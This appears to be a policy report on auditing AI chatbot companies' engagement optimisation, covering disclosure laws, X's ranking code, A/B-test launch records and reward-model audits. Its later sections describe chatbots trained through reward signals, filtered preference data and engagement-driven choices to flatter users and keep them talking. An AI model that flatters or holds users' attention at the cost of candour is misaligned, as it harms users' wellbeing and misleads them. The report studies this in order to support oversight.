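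Securities law protects investors, so a harm to users counts only when it is large enough to matter to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) draws on cybersecurity incident reporting for lessons on how SEC disclosure could cover AI. Disclosure modeled on incident reporting would probably capture a lawsuit or a recall more readily than a slow rise in the time users spend on a product.

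### Laws that require disclosure

Legislators wrote most of the laws below for social media or for safety emergencies, and few of them call for a chatbot's usage figures.

| Law | Who must disclose | What | To whom | Does it reach chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Makers of general-purpose AI models | Training methods, key design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for" | The EU's AI Office and national regulators, on request | Yes, through the underlying model |
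| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms that recommend content | The main criteria for recommendations and why they matter | The public, in the terms of service | Mostly not, since a private answer isn't content shared with the public |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Very large platforms and search engines | Data for checking compliance and studying risks to society | Regulators and approved researchers | Only services that the European Commission designates |
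| Minnesota's social media law, in force since July 2025 | Social media platforms | How they rank content, and experiments on users | The public | No |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis referrals and suicide-prevention protocols, yearly from July 2027 | A state health office | Yes, with many exemptions |
| China's algorithm filing rules | Services that can influence public opinion | The algorithm's type and purpose, and a self-assessment | The internet regulator, with a summary for the public | Yes |
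| China's rules on humanlike AI | Providers of AI that imitates human personality and emotion | Safety assessments | Regulators | Yes, especially companions |

Annex XI comes closest to covering what a model is for. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies that ignore it. But a company could answer in very general terms. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice gives a sample answer, in which a model learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences to become more useful. OpenAI could have written much the same about HH without mentioning thumbs ratings. To learn more, the AI Office would have to ask for each reward signal, its source and its weight.

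The annex covers the model, but many of the decisions that matter concern the product. A regulator could argue that choosing among candidate models by how often users return is a "key design choice", though a company might reply that it made the choice after training ended. The public won't see the answer, because regulators must keep such documents confidential. The requirement is still valuable because it puts on file a dated, written answer that a regulator can compare with what the company tells its users.

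Minnesota's law would reveal more if it covered chatbots, since the A/B test that led to HH was an experiment on users. Legislators could extend it by requiring chatbot companies to publish the goal metric and results of each large test.

US states have instead concentrated on what chatbots do. Sixteen states passed chatbot legislation in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026) by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. Many bills followed California's and would require disclosure that the chatbot isn't human, protocols for users in crisis, and annual reports on safety measures and incidents. They often also limit unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, treats it as manipulative for a companion chatbot to feign loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to leave.

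Outsiders can use a script to test whether a chatbot gives a reply forbidden by a ban like Washington's, and they don't have to prove why it gives that reply. But a company can comply with the ban and still choose every version of its chatbot by how often teenagers come back. The annual reports won't reveal this, because they cover crises, not ordinary use.

The laws also have practical weaknesses. The Virginia commission's staff warned that the exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots, that nobody is responsible for clarifying terms such as "reasonable efforts", and that attorneys general lack resources. One Virginia bill would have required quarterly reports and safety test findings to be made public, but legislators sent it for study instead. No federal chatbot law had passed by August 2026, although the FTC had ordered several companies to answer questions about companion chatbots.

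The Virginia commission, known as JCOTS, also suggested giving users a summary of their usage after each session. If several thousand volunteers pooled their summaries, then even without the company's cooperation, auditors could estimate the distribution of time spent. They would have to correct for differences between volunteers and other users.

China has gone furthest in regulating what AI products are designed to achieve. Its draft rules on humanlike AI, published in December 2025, barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. The final rules took effect in July 2026. Companies have also had to file descriptions of their recommendation algorithms since 2022, and rules on generative AI extended that duty to chatbots in 2023. The public part of a filing is the company's own short account of what the algorithm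 does and what it is for. How well a ban on design goals works depends on how well the regulator inspects those goals, and outsiders can't see what it checks.

### X's code as a test of transparency

Legislators could also require companies to publish their code. X, formerly Twitter, did so voluntarily in March 2023, when it released much of the code that chose posts for users' feeds. The system estimated the probability that a user would take each of several actions on a post, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added the results. Documentation published with the code gave the weights at the time. A like had a weight of 0.5, and opening a post's conversation and staying for at least two minutes had a weight of 10.

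That second weight is direct evidence of a reward for time spent, and it would contradict a pledge like OpenAI's if X had made one. For example, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a two-minute stay scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.06. A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a stay scores 0.11, so it ranks higher. If the weight on staying were zero, the first post would rank higher, with a score of 0.05 against 0.01.

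However, the weights alone don't show how much time spent mattered. For the first post, likes had a twentieth of the weight of long stays but contributed five times as much, because they were a hundred times as likely. Outsiders would also need the predicted probabilities for real posts, which depend on the trained model and on users' data.

The 2023 release also contained labels for posts by Elon Musk, by Democrats and by Republicans. An engineer said the company used the labels only to measure how changes affected different groups, and X soon deleted them. Outsiders could tell from the code that someone had measured the reach of Musk's posts, but not whether a drop in that reach had ever stopped a launch.

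X published a newer system in January 2026, built on a model similar to the one behind Grok. It has a term for the time a user spends on a post, but X left out the weights. Outsiders can therefore see that time spent can affect the ranking, but not whether its weight is large or zero.

Published chatbot training code would have the same limitation. In the earlier example of two new reward signals that together favoured flattery, the code would be the same whether each signal had a fifth of the weight or none. An auditor would learn more from one page of dated settings than from the whole codebase.

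### What researchers have obtained in Europe

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. The first covers data that is already public, such as posts, comments and view counts. Researchers have mostly obtained this kind so far, through tools such as TikTok's Research API and Meta's Content Library. They can use it to study what spreads on a platform, but not which metrics its managers were trying to raise.

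Researchers have struggled to get even public data from platforms. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. In December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The second route opened on October 29, 2025, and covers private data. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the project and the applicant's independence and can then require the platform to provide the data. The Commission's detailed rules give examples of what researchers may request, including people's engagement histories and the results of A/B tests. Those test results could give researchers the evidence that matters most for checking claims about optimization. Auditors have separate access through the audits the act requires.

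For chatbots, researchers' access to data under the act depends on designation. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 41 million for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to March 2025, and about 120 million over the six months to September. The act required OpenAI to publish these figures, but they count only search, and a designation limited to search might leave out the long personal conversations that most concern critics. A researcher must also show that a project concerns a risk to society, such as harm to mental health, because checking whether a company keeps its word isn't enough by itself.

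### Objections to disclosure

Companies object that their metrics and reward settings are trade secrets. The objection is serious for exact weights, which competitors could copy and spammers could exploit, but weaker for usage figures. A rival would gain little from learning that 1% of users spend more than two hours a day with ChatGPT, and oil producers still compete while publishing their production costs. Regulators can also receive the sensitive parts confidentially, as they do under Annex XI. Article 40 lets a platform object to a researcher's request to protect trade secrets, but the platform must then propose another way to meet the request.

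Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations, but it rarely justifies withholding counts, because a company can use differential privacy, which adds random noise to a count to hide whether any one person is in it. Suppose 20,000 of a million teenagers used a chatbot for more than three hours in a day. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 would give each of them strong protection and would typically change the count of 20,000 by less than 0.1%. Each additional release gradually weakens the protection, so the company would have to limit how many such figures it publishes. Small groups are harder to report accurately, because the same noise could overwhelm a count of 20.

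In the United States, the hardest objection is constitutional. California passed a law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirements.

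Rules requiring usage metrics are easier to defend, because US courts have long been more tolerant of making a business disclose plain facts about its own service, such as the number of accounts active for more than three hours. Whether a product is "addictive" or "manipulative" is more like the judgements in *Bonta*, so courts would be more likely to strike down a law that made companies describe themselves in those terms. A reporting law therefore has a better chance of surviving if it requires counts and experiment results and lets readers draw their own conclusions. Judges may still disagree about which disclosures a law can require, particularly since courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

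Finally, companies can game any metric they have to publish. OpenAI's figure for teenagers who chat for more than three hours straight, for example, would be easy to improve. If a break reminder interrupts a four-hour session for five minutes, and the company counts that as the end of a session, the user drops out of the statistic while spending almost as much time as before. Total minutes per account would expose this, so a disclosure rule should require both figures. Regulators can also require companies to keep the underlying logs for several years, then request a breakdown without announcing it in advance, because it is much harder to tune a product to a number the company doesn't expect to report.

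## Auditing A/B tests and launch decisions

Records of past A/B tests can show what a company did when a change made people use its product more but left them worse off, because each test normally ends in a decision to launch or not. Even detailed usage figures don't show this. With enough test records, an auditor can estimate how much harm to users the company accepted for a given gain in usage.

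### What the records contain

A complete record of one experiment contains:

- the hypothesis, meaning what the team changed and what it expected to happen
- the versions it compared, including the model and the system prompt
- the users in each group, how the company assigned them, and the dates
- the goal metrics and guardrail metrics, and when the team chose them
- the result for every metric, with its margin of error
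- the launch decision, the reasons for it, and who approved it

The travel website Booking.com was keeping most of this by 2017, when it was running more than a thousand experiments at a time. *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (Lopez Kaufman, Pitchforth and Vermeer, 2017) reports that the company put every change through an experiment, even bug fixes. The company's archive went back to its first experiment and showed the hypothesis, the final decision and the results exactly as the team had seen them. Teams had to name in advance the metrics they expected to change, which made it harder to pick a flattering one afterwards.

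AI companies may be less organized. In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, wrote that in many organizations this knowledge is scattered across documents, if anyone writes it down at all. They agreed that such records are valuable but disagreed on how much detail to require, since colleagues annoyed by long forms might fill them in badly. They also want companies to record abandoned and inconclusive ideas, because otherwise an archive may mostly preserve successes and memorable failures.

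An investigator who has the approver's name knows whom to interview. The former officials writing for Georgetown Law wanted AI companies to document who authorized each release. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch, so an auditor can reasonably ask for a dated approval of every update since then.

### How companies turn results into decisions

A test usually moves several metrics, often in different directions, so some companies combine them into a single score called an overall evaluation criterion. In a hypothetical example, the score is 0.8 times the change in retention (in percentage points) plus 0.2 times the change in wellbeing (in points on a 100-point survey), and the company launches any version that scores above zero. A version that raises retention by 0.1 percentage points can lower wellbeing by almost 0.4 points and still launch.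 An auditor who obtains the formula can read this trade-off directly from it.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou et al., 2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past A/B tests to estimate how much different launch rules would have raised its "north star" metric, the outcome it ultimately wanted. Netflix then adopted a new combined metric. An auditor should ask whether an AI company has done a similar study, because the company would have to name the outcome that all its other metrics serve. The paper gives long-term retention and revenue as examples of north stars, but this is a general remark, not evidence about any one company.

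Spotify keeps its metrics separate instead of combining them into a single score. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains that such a score takes prolonged research to design and can be hard for teams to interpret. The paper proposes that a team launch a change if at least one success metric improves, every guardrail metric stays within its limit, nothing else clearly gets worse, and the experiment ran properly. The success metric in its example is minutes of music played, the kind of goal that a pledge like OpenAI's rules out.

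The same result can pass or fail depending on how the company tests for harm. Suppose wellbeing falls by 0.2 points in an experiment on a new version, with a standard error of 0.3, and the company tolerates a fall of up to 0.5. In a guardrail test like Spotify's, the team has to show that the fall is smaller than the limit. The true fall could plausibly be as large as 0.2 + 1.64 × 0.3 = 0.69, so the version fails. In what Spotify calls a deterioration test, the version fails only if the data show that wellbeing fell. Wellbeing could plausibly have risen by as much as 0.29, so the version passes. A company that measures wellbeing imprecisely and uses only deterioration tests will seldom find a reason to stop a launch.

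Some companies now have AI agents do part of this work, which can make their rules easier to inspect. *AgentX* (2026) reproduces the instructions for an agent that monitors A/B tests at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The agent reads a test's goal metrics, guardrail limits and minimum length from a configuration file. If a test runs on both of the company's apps, the change can't stay if it violates a guardrail on either one. An auditor could ask for every past version of such a file and check whether anyone had loosened a limit before an important launch.

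### Why launches are better evidence than mission statements

A company can promise in its mission statement to make a product popular, useful and good for people without ranking these aims. In many experiments it doesn't have to rank them either, because everything improves together. But in many cases engagement "does trade off with quality", as the researcher Ravi Iyer said in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*. Staff then have to make a choice that affects users and revenue, and they usually don't expect an outsider to read about it.

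OpenAI says its decision to launch HH on the basis of an A/B test was a mistake. A pattern across dozens of such decisions would be much harder to explain as a mistake than a single one.

### How to audit the records

1. Obtain a list of every experiment in the period, including those the company stopped or abandoned. The auditor should watch the export from the experiment system, because a list that staff prepared may leave things out.
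2. Check the list against the release logs. The auditor picks releases at random and looks for the experiment behind each one.
3. Take every major launch and a random sample of the other experiments.
4. Recompute the results of some of them from raw data.
5. Read the documents behind every case in which important metrics conflicted.

Starting from the releases in step 2 can help auditors find experiments that a company deleted from its list. Sampling the list would miss these experiments, but the product still changed on a certain date. The code also often contains switches that determine who gets which version, and these can show that a test took place.

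The random sample can be fairly small. If 5% of the records were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain at least one bad record about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Sixty clean records are therefore good evidence that fewer than about 5% are wrong. A random sample can still miss the most important record, so the auditor should also check every major launch.

An auditor recomputing a result starts by checking the number of users in each group. If a company meant to split users evenly and has 500,000 in one group and 505,000 in the other, chance is a very unlikely explanation, since it typically produces a gap of about 1,000. Something removed people from one group, and if they were the unhappiest users, the result is unreliable. Booking.com calculated common metrics in two separate systems, maintained by engineers who did not review each other's code, and looked for discrepancies. An auditor can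 likewise compare the company's figures with an independent calculation, and can add measurements the company didn't choose, such as minutes per account.

A list of A/B tests leaves out versions that never reached users. Companies can screen candidate models on stored questions, with simulated users, or on live questions while users see only the old model's answer. A company could reject every less engaging candidate at this stage and then run fair A/B tests on the rest. The auditor therefore needs the screening results too.

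Large model updates are too rare to analyze statistically. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so an auditor would have to read the file on each one. But OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to a model independently before combining them, and those tests give an auditor more decisions to study.

Some companies also keep a small group of users on an old version for months to measure the combined effect of many launches. If everyone else spends much more time on the product than this group does, the launches together raised time spent, even if no single experiment showed a clear increase.

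### Estimating the trade-off a company accepted

Suppose an auditor finds 80 experiments in which retention and a survey measure of wellbeing moved in opposite directions. (All numbers here are invented.)

| Result of the experiment | Experiments | Launched | Share launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention rose, wellbeing fell | 40 | 31 | 77.5% |
| Retention fell, wellbeing rose | 40 | 6 | 15% |

The odds of a launch were 31 to 9 in the first row and 6 to 34 in the second, so they were about 20 times higher when retention was the metric that rose. With only 80 experiments, the true ratio could be from about 6 to 61, but chance can't plausibly explain the whole difference.

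These counts show which metric usually won, but not how much wellbeing the company would give up for a given gain in retention. To estimate that, the auditor needs the size of each change and can fit a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a launch, *p*, depends on the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *R* + *c* × *W*

*R* is the change in retention, in tenths of a percentage point, and *W* is the change in wellbeing, in tenths of a point on the survey. The regression finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the company's decisions. The ratio *b*/*c* is the fall in wellbeing that cancels the appeal of a one-unit rise in retention.

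Suppose the regression gives *a* = −0.25, *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.15. A typical experiment in the first row raised retention by 0.3 percentage points and lowered wellbeing by 0.2 points, so the right-hand side is −0.25 + 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.25, or a 78% chance of launch. If retention had fallen and wellbeing had risen by the same amounts, the right-hand side would be −1.75, or a 15% chance. The ratio *b*/*c* is 0.6/0.15 = 4, so the company would accept a loss of 0.4 points of wellbeing for a gain of 0.1 percentage points in retention. Had wellbeing not fallen in the typical experiment, the chance of launch would have been 82%, so the fall lowered it by only about five percentage points.

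The sizes matter because very different companies could produce the same table. A company with *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0 ignores wellbeing, while one with *b* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.6 gives up only 0.15 points of wellbeing for the same gain in retention. Both would launch 78% of the typical versions in the first row and 15% of those in the second. To tell them apart, the auditor needs experiments with other proportions, such as a tiny gain in retention and a large fall in wellbeing, or experiments in which both metrics moved in the same direction.

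Even then the estimate may be imprecise. If the margin of error on *c* is 0.2 either way, its true value could be from −0.05 to 0.35, and the auditor can't rule out that wellbeing had no influence. The auditor could then report only a lower bound on how much wellbeing the company gave up for retention.

*Learning What Evaluators Value*, a 2026 paper, uses a similar method to study other decisions. It infers evaluators' preferences from their scores on separate criteria and their overall verdicts, and allows for differences between evaluators and contexts. An auditor should allow for these differences too, since one executive may approve a launch that another would have stopped.

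A strict guardrail also doesn't fit a formula in which every extra point counts equally. If the company ignores falls in wellbeing of up to 0.5 points and blocks any launch with a larger fall, no single rate of exchange describes its decisions. A plot of the share of changes launched against the size of the fall would show a sudden drop at 0.5.

The pattern in the table would be strong evidence against a company's claim to put users' wellbeing first, though it wouldn't contradict a pledge about time spent.

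### What could mislead the auditor

An incomplete list could hide much of the pattern. If the company left out 20 of the 31 launches in the first row, the auditor would see 11 launches out of the remaining 20, or 55%, and might think the decisions were nearly balanced.

The company could also object that most of the falls in wellbeing were noise. If the surveys have a standard error of 0.3 points, a fall of 0.2 is weak evidence of harm, and a team that launched anyway may have cared about wellbeing but doubted the measurement. The auditor can rerun the analysis using only experiments in which both changes were clearly larger than chance would produce. If few or none qualify, the auditor can report that the company wasn't measuring wellbeing well enough to protect it.

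Teams that watch an experiment every day may stop it when retention happens to look good. The recorded gain is then too large on average, and a slower harm may not have appeared yet. The auditor's regression should still use the figures that decision-makers saw, because they acted on those. Recomputed results are better for estimating the effects on users. Wellbeing may have fallen more, and retention risen less, than anyone at the company realized.

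A team can also choose a wellbeing measure that hardly ever changes. An auditor can test for this by checking whether the measure changed in cases where users plainly suffered, such as a version the company later withdrew because of complaints. If the team chose its metrics after seeing the results, the auditor can tell from the dates in the record.

Finally, the company may have had other reasons for its decisions. Perhaps the versions that raised retention were also cheaper to run, or fixed a security problem. The auditor can add cost to the regression, and should read the memos for the 15 exceptions in the table (nine versions that the company held back and six that it launched despite lower retention). The company looks better than it does from the totals alone if it held back the nine because of wellbeing, and worse if all nine had technical faults. Companies also run some experiments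 only to learn something, with no possibility of a launch. Chou and colleagues mention examples at Netflix. The auditor should exclude such experiments, but only if the company labelled them that way before it saw the results.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

An auditor can do all this competently and still mislead the public if the company decides what the auditor sees. Facebook, for example, settled with the FTC over its privacy practices in 2011 and agreed to an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, and the first three assessments were favourable. The privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of the third, which found that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness".

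That assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017. In December 2015 the Guardian reported that the maker of a personality quiz had sold data on millions of Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. According to the Delaware judge Slights (2019), in *In re Facebook, Inc. Section 220 Litigation*, about 270,000 people had installed the quiz, which also collected data about their friends, bringing the total to more than 87 million people. Facebook obtained written assurances that the buyers had destroyed the data, and it considered the matter closed until newspapers reported in March 2018 that Cambridge Analytica had kept it. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* noted that it was not known whether PwC had heard about any of this.

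Facebook argued in the Delaware case that outsiders had got around adequate controls in a way it hadn't anticipated. But the assessments had given the FTC at least one warning. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that PwC's first assessment, delivered in 2013, included a caveat about the makers of phones and other devices, which had privileged access to users' data.

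But PwC's method was unlikely to find problems that Facebook had overlooked. Gray (2018) explained in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* that Facebook and Google had both chosen a kind of review in which management describes its controls and selects the criteria, and the assessor checks that description. To show how reviews can differ, she used a security expert's example in which one assessor confirms that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while another tries to set up an account with a weak one. The contracts with the assessors were secret, and the FTC heavily redacted the published reports.

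Gray also found no sign that the assessors had listed the privacy promises the companies made publicly outside their official policies and checked whether the companies kept them. An audit of optimization claims with the same gap would be of little use, since companies make those claims mostly in blog posts and interviews. The Daily Herald quoted William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, as saying that the country had been "trying to do it on the cheap" in overseeing Facebook.

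The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) set much stricter terms. The FTC must approve the assessor, who can't rely primarily on management's statements and must identify the evidence for its findings and explain why it is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts, and the assessor can't withhold documents from the FTC as trade secrets. Only the independent directors on the board's privacy committee can vote to remove the assessor, and they meet with the assessor every quarter without management present.

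In 2021 Facebook submitted the first report under these terms. Writing for the company, Protti (2021) said in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement with the FTC had already improved virtually every aspect of its approach to privacy. But in May 2023 the FTC announced that the assessor had identified "several gaps and weaknesses", which the FTC said posed substantial risks to the public. Meta called the FTC's action a "political stunt", according to JD Supra's *In this corner, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC)* (2023).

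The FTC redacted so much of the public document that it isn't clear what the gaps were, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023), so outsiders can't easily judge who was right. The stricter terms may well have led to a tougher assessment, but this is a single case, and Facebook's privacy program changed at the same time.

The FTC also proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*. An auditor with that much power over launches would probably get quick answers from the company, but the company would also have much more reason to want a lenient auditor.

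### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data. The auditor issues a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential information. The first reports came out in late 2024.

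To keep auditors independent, the act bars them from accepting a fee that depends on the result, auditing the same company under the act for more than ten years in a row, or selling it related services in the year before or after the audit. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient.

These audits check whether a company met its legal obligations, which may not cover what it told the public. A platform must accurately describe the main criteria behind its recommendations, and an auditor can compare that description with the system. But if the company said in an interview that it doesn't try to hold people's attention, the auditor has no duty to test that. The act also requires platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' mental wellbeing, which gives auditors their best grounds for examining launch decisions.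 An auditor could reasonably ask for a list of launches in which a wellbeing measure fell, and what the company did about each one. As with researchers' access to data, a chatbot comes under these rules only if the European Commission designates it.

### The 2020 election studies with Meta

Meta made a more ambitious attempt at independence when it partnered with outside academics during the 2020 US election. In one of the studies, published in *Science* in 2023, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either a chronological feed or the usual algorithmic one for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes barely changed.

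The academics accepted no payment from Meta, registered their analyses in advance, and had the final say over the papers' content. But Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project, wrote in *Science* that the research was rigorous but that the arrangement shouldn't be a model for the future, because the researchers were independent only by Meta's permission. They depended on the company even to learn what data existed.

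In a 2024 critique in *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that during the experiment, Meta had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims about voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed, which the control group saw. Readers might therefore have concluded that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does, even though the study had partly measured an emergency version.

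Despite the critique, the random comparison is still a valid measure of the difference between a chronological feed and the feed Facebook was running at the time. The paper also cautioned that a different algorithm might have given different results. Meta had announced some of its emergency measures publicly, but few readers would have connected them to the results. An auditor can avoid this problem by asking for a dated log of every change that affected either group and printing the relevant changes next to the result.

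Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the findings as further evidence that the company's platforms alone don't cause harmful polarization. Some of the outside researchers objected that this went beyond what they had found. Even without a veto over a report, a company can influence how people understand it by publishing its own interpretation first.

### Terms for access, payment, publication and privacy

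The auditor, not the company, should choose the sample, the metrics and the staff to interview. The contract should also require the company to disclose material facts that the auditor didn't ask about, as the 2020 Facebook order does, because an outsider can't ask about an experiment without knowing it exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to training processes, governance records and staff interviews, with more access for audits meant to give more assurance. It lists addiction to AI among the risks that auditors should cover, so launch records would fall within such an audit.

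Payment is harder to arrange. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and they call for new payment models. An experiment supports one of these models. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could pay into a fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors. A chatbot's behavior is harder to measure than factory pollution, so rechecking would take more skill, but auditors would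 have much the same incentive to please whoever pays them.

The auditor should publish the conclusion on a date set in advance, before the company comments on it. The company can correct factual errors but shouldn't be able to change the verdict. The published version should quote each public statement tested, include the contract terms, and describe the kind of information removed in each redaction. Brundage and colleagues would share the full report with the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A verdict on launch decisions should therefore expire if the company adopts a new combined score or loosens a guardrail.

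Most of the auditor's work doesn't involve anyone's conversations. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, a 2024 paper, describes a platform that logs the average and variance of every metric for each version in an experiment, along with how the metrics vary together. An auditor can use these to calculate the effect on any weighted combination of the metrics, with its margin of error, without seeing individual users' data. Only the recomputation in step 4 requires individual records. The auditor can do it on the company's machines, with names removed, and take away only totals.

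## Auditing what the model was trained to do

Launch records show how a company chose among finished versions of a chatbot. An auditor needs post-training records to find out what the company rewarded while making those versions. A company can train for engagement without giving session length any weight in its training settings, so the auditor has to read several kinds of records together.

### Where a target can hide in the records

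| Record | What the auditor looks for | How an engagement target could hide there |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals and their weights | Every signal, its source, its weight and the date of each change | Under a neutral name such as "satisfaction", for a score that predicts return visits |
| Instructions to human and AI graders | The qualities that graders must reward | In a request to pick the answer that makes them want to keep talking |
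| Preference data | Whose choices the company kept and whose it dropped | In a filter that keeps only users who came back |
| Reward models | The outcome each one predicts, and what raises its scores | In a liking for flattery or closing questions that the model picked up from its data |
| Training configurations | The data, prompts and methods behind each released version | In a training method that the company chose because it raised engagement |
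| System prompts added later | Every version, with dates | In an instruction to end answers with a question |

OpenAI's thumbs-rating signal of April 2025 belongs in the first row. Meta's detailed published accounts of two of its own systems show why the first row isn't enough.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of the Meta AI chatbot trained partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to an answer. In every version, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while a reward model that predicted Love reactions had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers picked Love reactions partly because they correlate with retention. When the share of a new user's first-day answers that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared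 with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. The settings file wouldn't contain this reasoning, and an auditor who saw only the weights would conclude that Meta was training for users' approval. An auditor therefore has to ask why the company chose each signal.

In an A/B test, the version with the largest weight on Love received 28% more Love reactions than the version with no weight on it. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. An outsider testing this chatbot for engagement hooks might well have given it a good score, even though its makers had chosen the reward with retention in mind.

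The second system had engagement as its stated goal. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. Yet the researchers decided against using predictions of user behaviour as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, the stage in which scores make some answers more likely. One reason was that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The reward came mainly from the choices of trained graders, and engagement entered by other routes:

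- Graders ranked answers by how engaging they were.
- A model that predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes helped select the answers that the chatbot learned to imitate.
- Meta switched to a different training algorithm because it produced more engagement in an A/B test.

A company can also try to increase engagement and fail. One of Meta's model versions scored unusually well with a reward model, but its users engaged 2.9% less. Usage figures alone would not have indicated that Meta was trying to increase engagement.

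Preference data can train a model toward a target such as repeat visits without containing any usage figures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of users prefer candid answers and half prefer flattering ones. Within a week, 60% of those who prefer flattery come back, compared with 40% of those who prefer candour. If the company trains only on the choices of people who came back, 60% of the choices in its training file favour flattery. A reward model that fits those choices will score the flattering answer about 0.41 points higher (ln(0.6/0.4)), although users as a whole had no preference. The company may have added the filter for an innocent reason, such as removing fake accounts. To find the filter, the auditor needs the raw choices and the code that turned them into the training file.

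The auditor can also compare the answers that graders chose with those they rejected. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train several reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, graders picked that answer 65.5% of the time. An auditor could do a similar count for closing questions or compliments in an afternoon.

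Some of these records may not exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says that developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, and that poor logging makes audits harder. The EU AI Act's documentation duty may improve this. Meanwhile, an auditor can start from the released model and trace back through every training run that led to it. If nobody can produce the settings for one of those runs, the auditor should report that.

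### Testing a reward model with matched pairs

An auditor who can run the reward model can measure its preferences directly:

1. Take a few hundred real questions, with an ordinary answer to each.
2. Write a second version of each answer that differs in one feature, such as flattery, length or a closing question.
3. Have the reward model score both versions, and average the differences.
4. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to choose between the same two versions.

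Here are invented results for 200 pairs of each kind. The last column uses the earlier formula to turn a gap in scores into a predicted preference.

| Change to the answer | Average change in score | Predicted chance that a grader prefers the changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| A compliment to the user | +0.5 | 62% |
| A closing question that invites the user to continue | +0.3 | 57% |
| Padding that adds no information | +0.1 | 52% |
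| A factual error | −0.4 | 40% |

If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each average has a margin of error of about 0.2. The effect of padding could therefore be chance, but the others are probably real. The factual error is included for comparison because scores have no natural unit. If the effects add up, a flattering, wrong answer scores 0.1 points higher than a plain, correct one.

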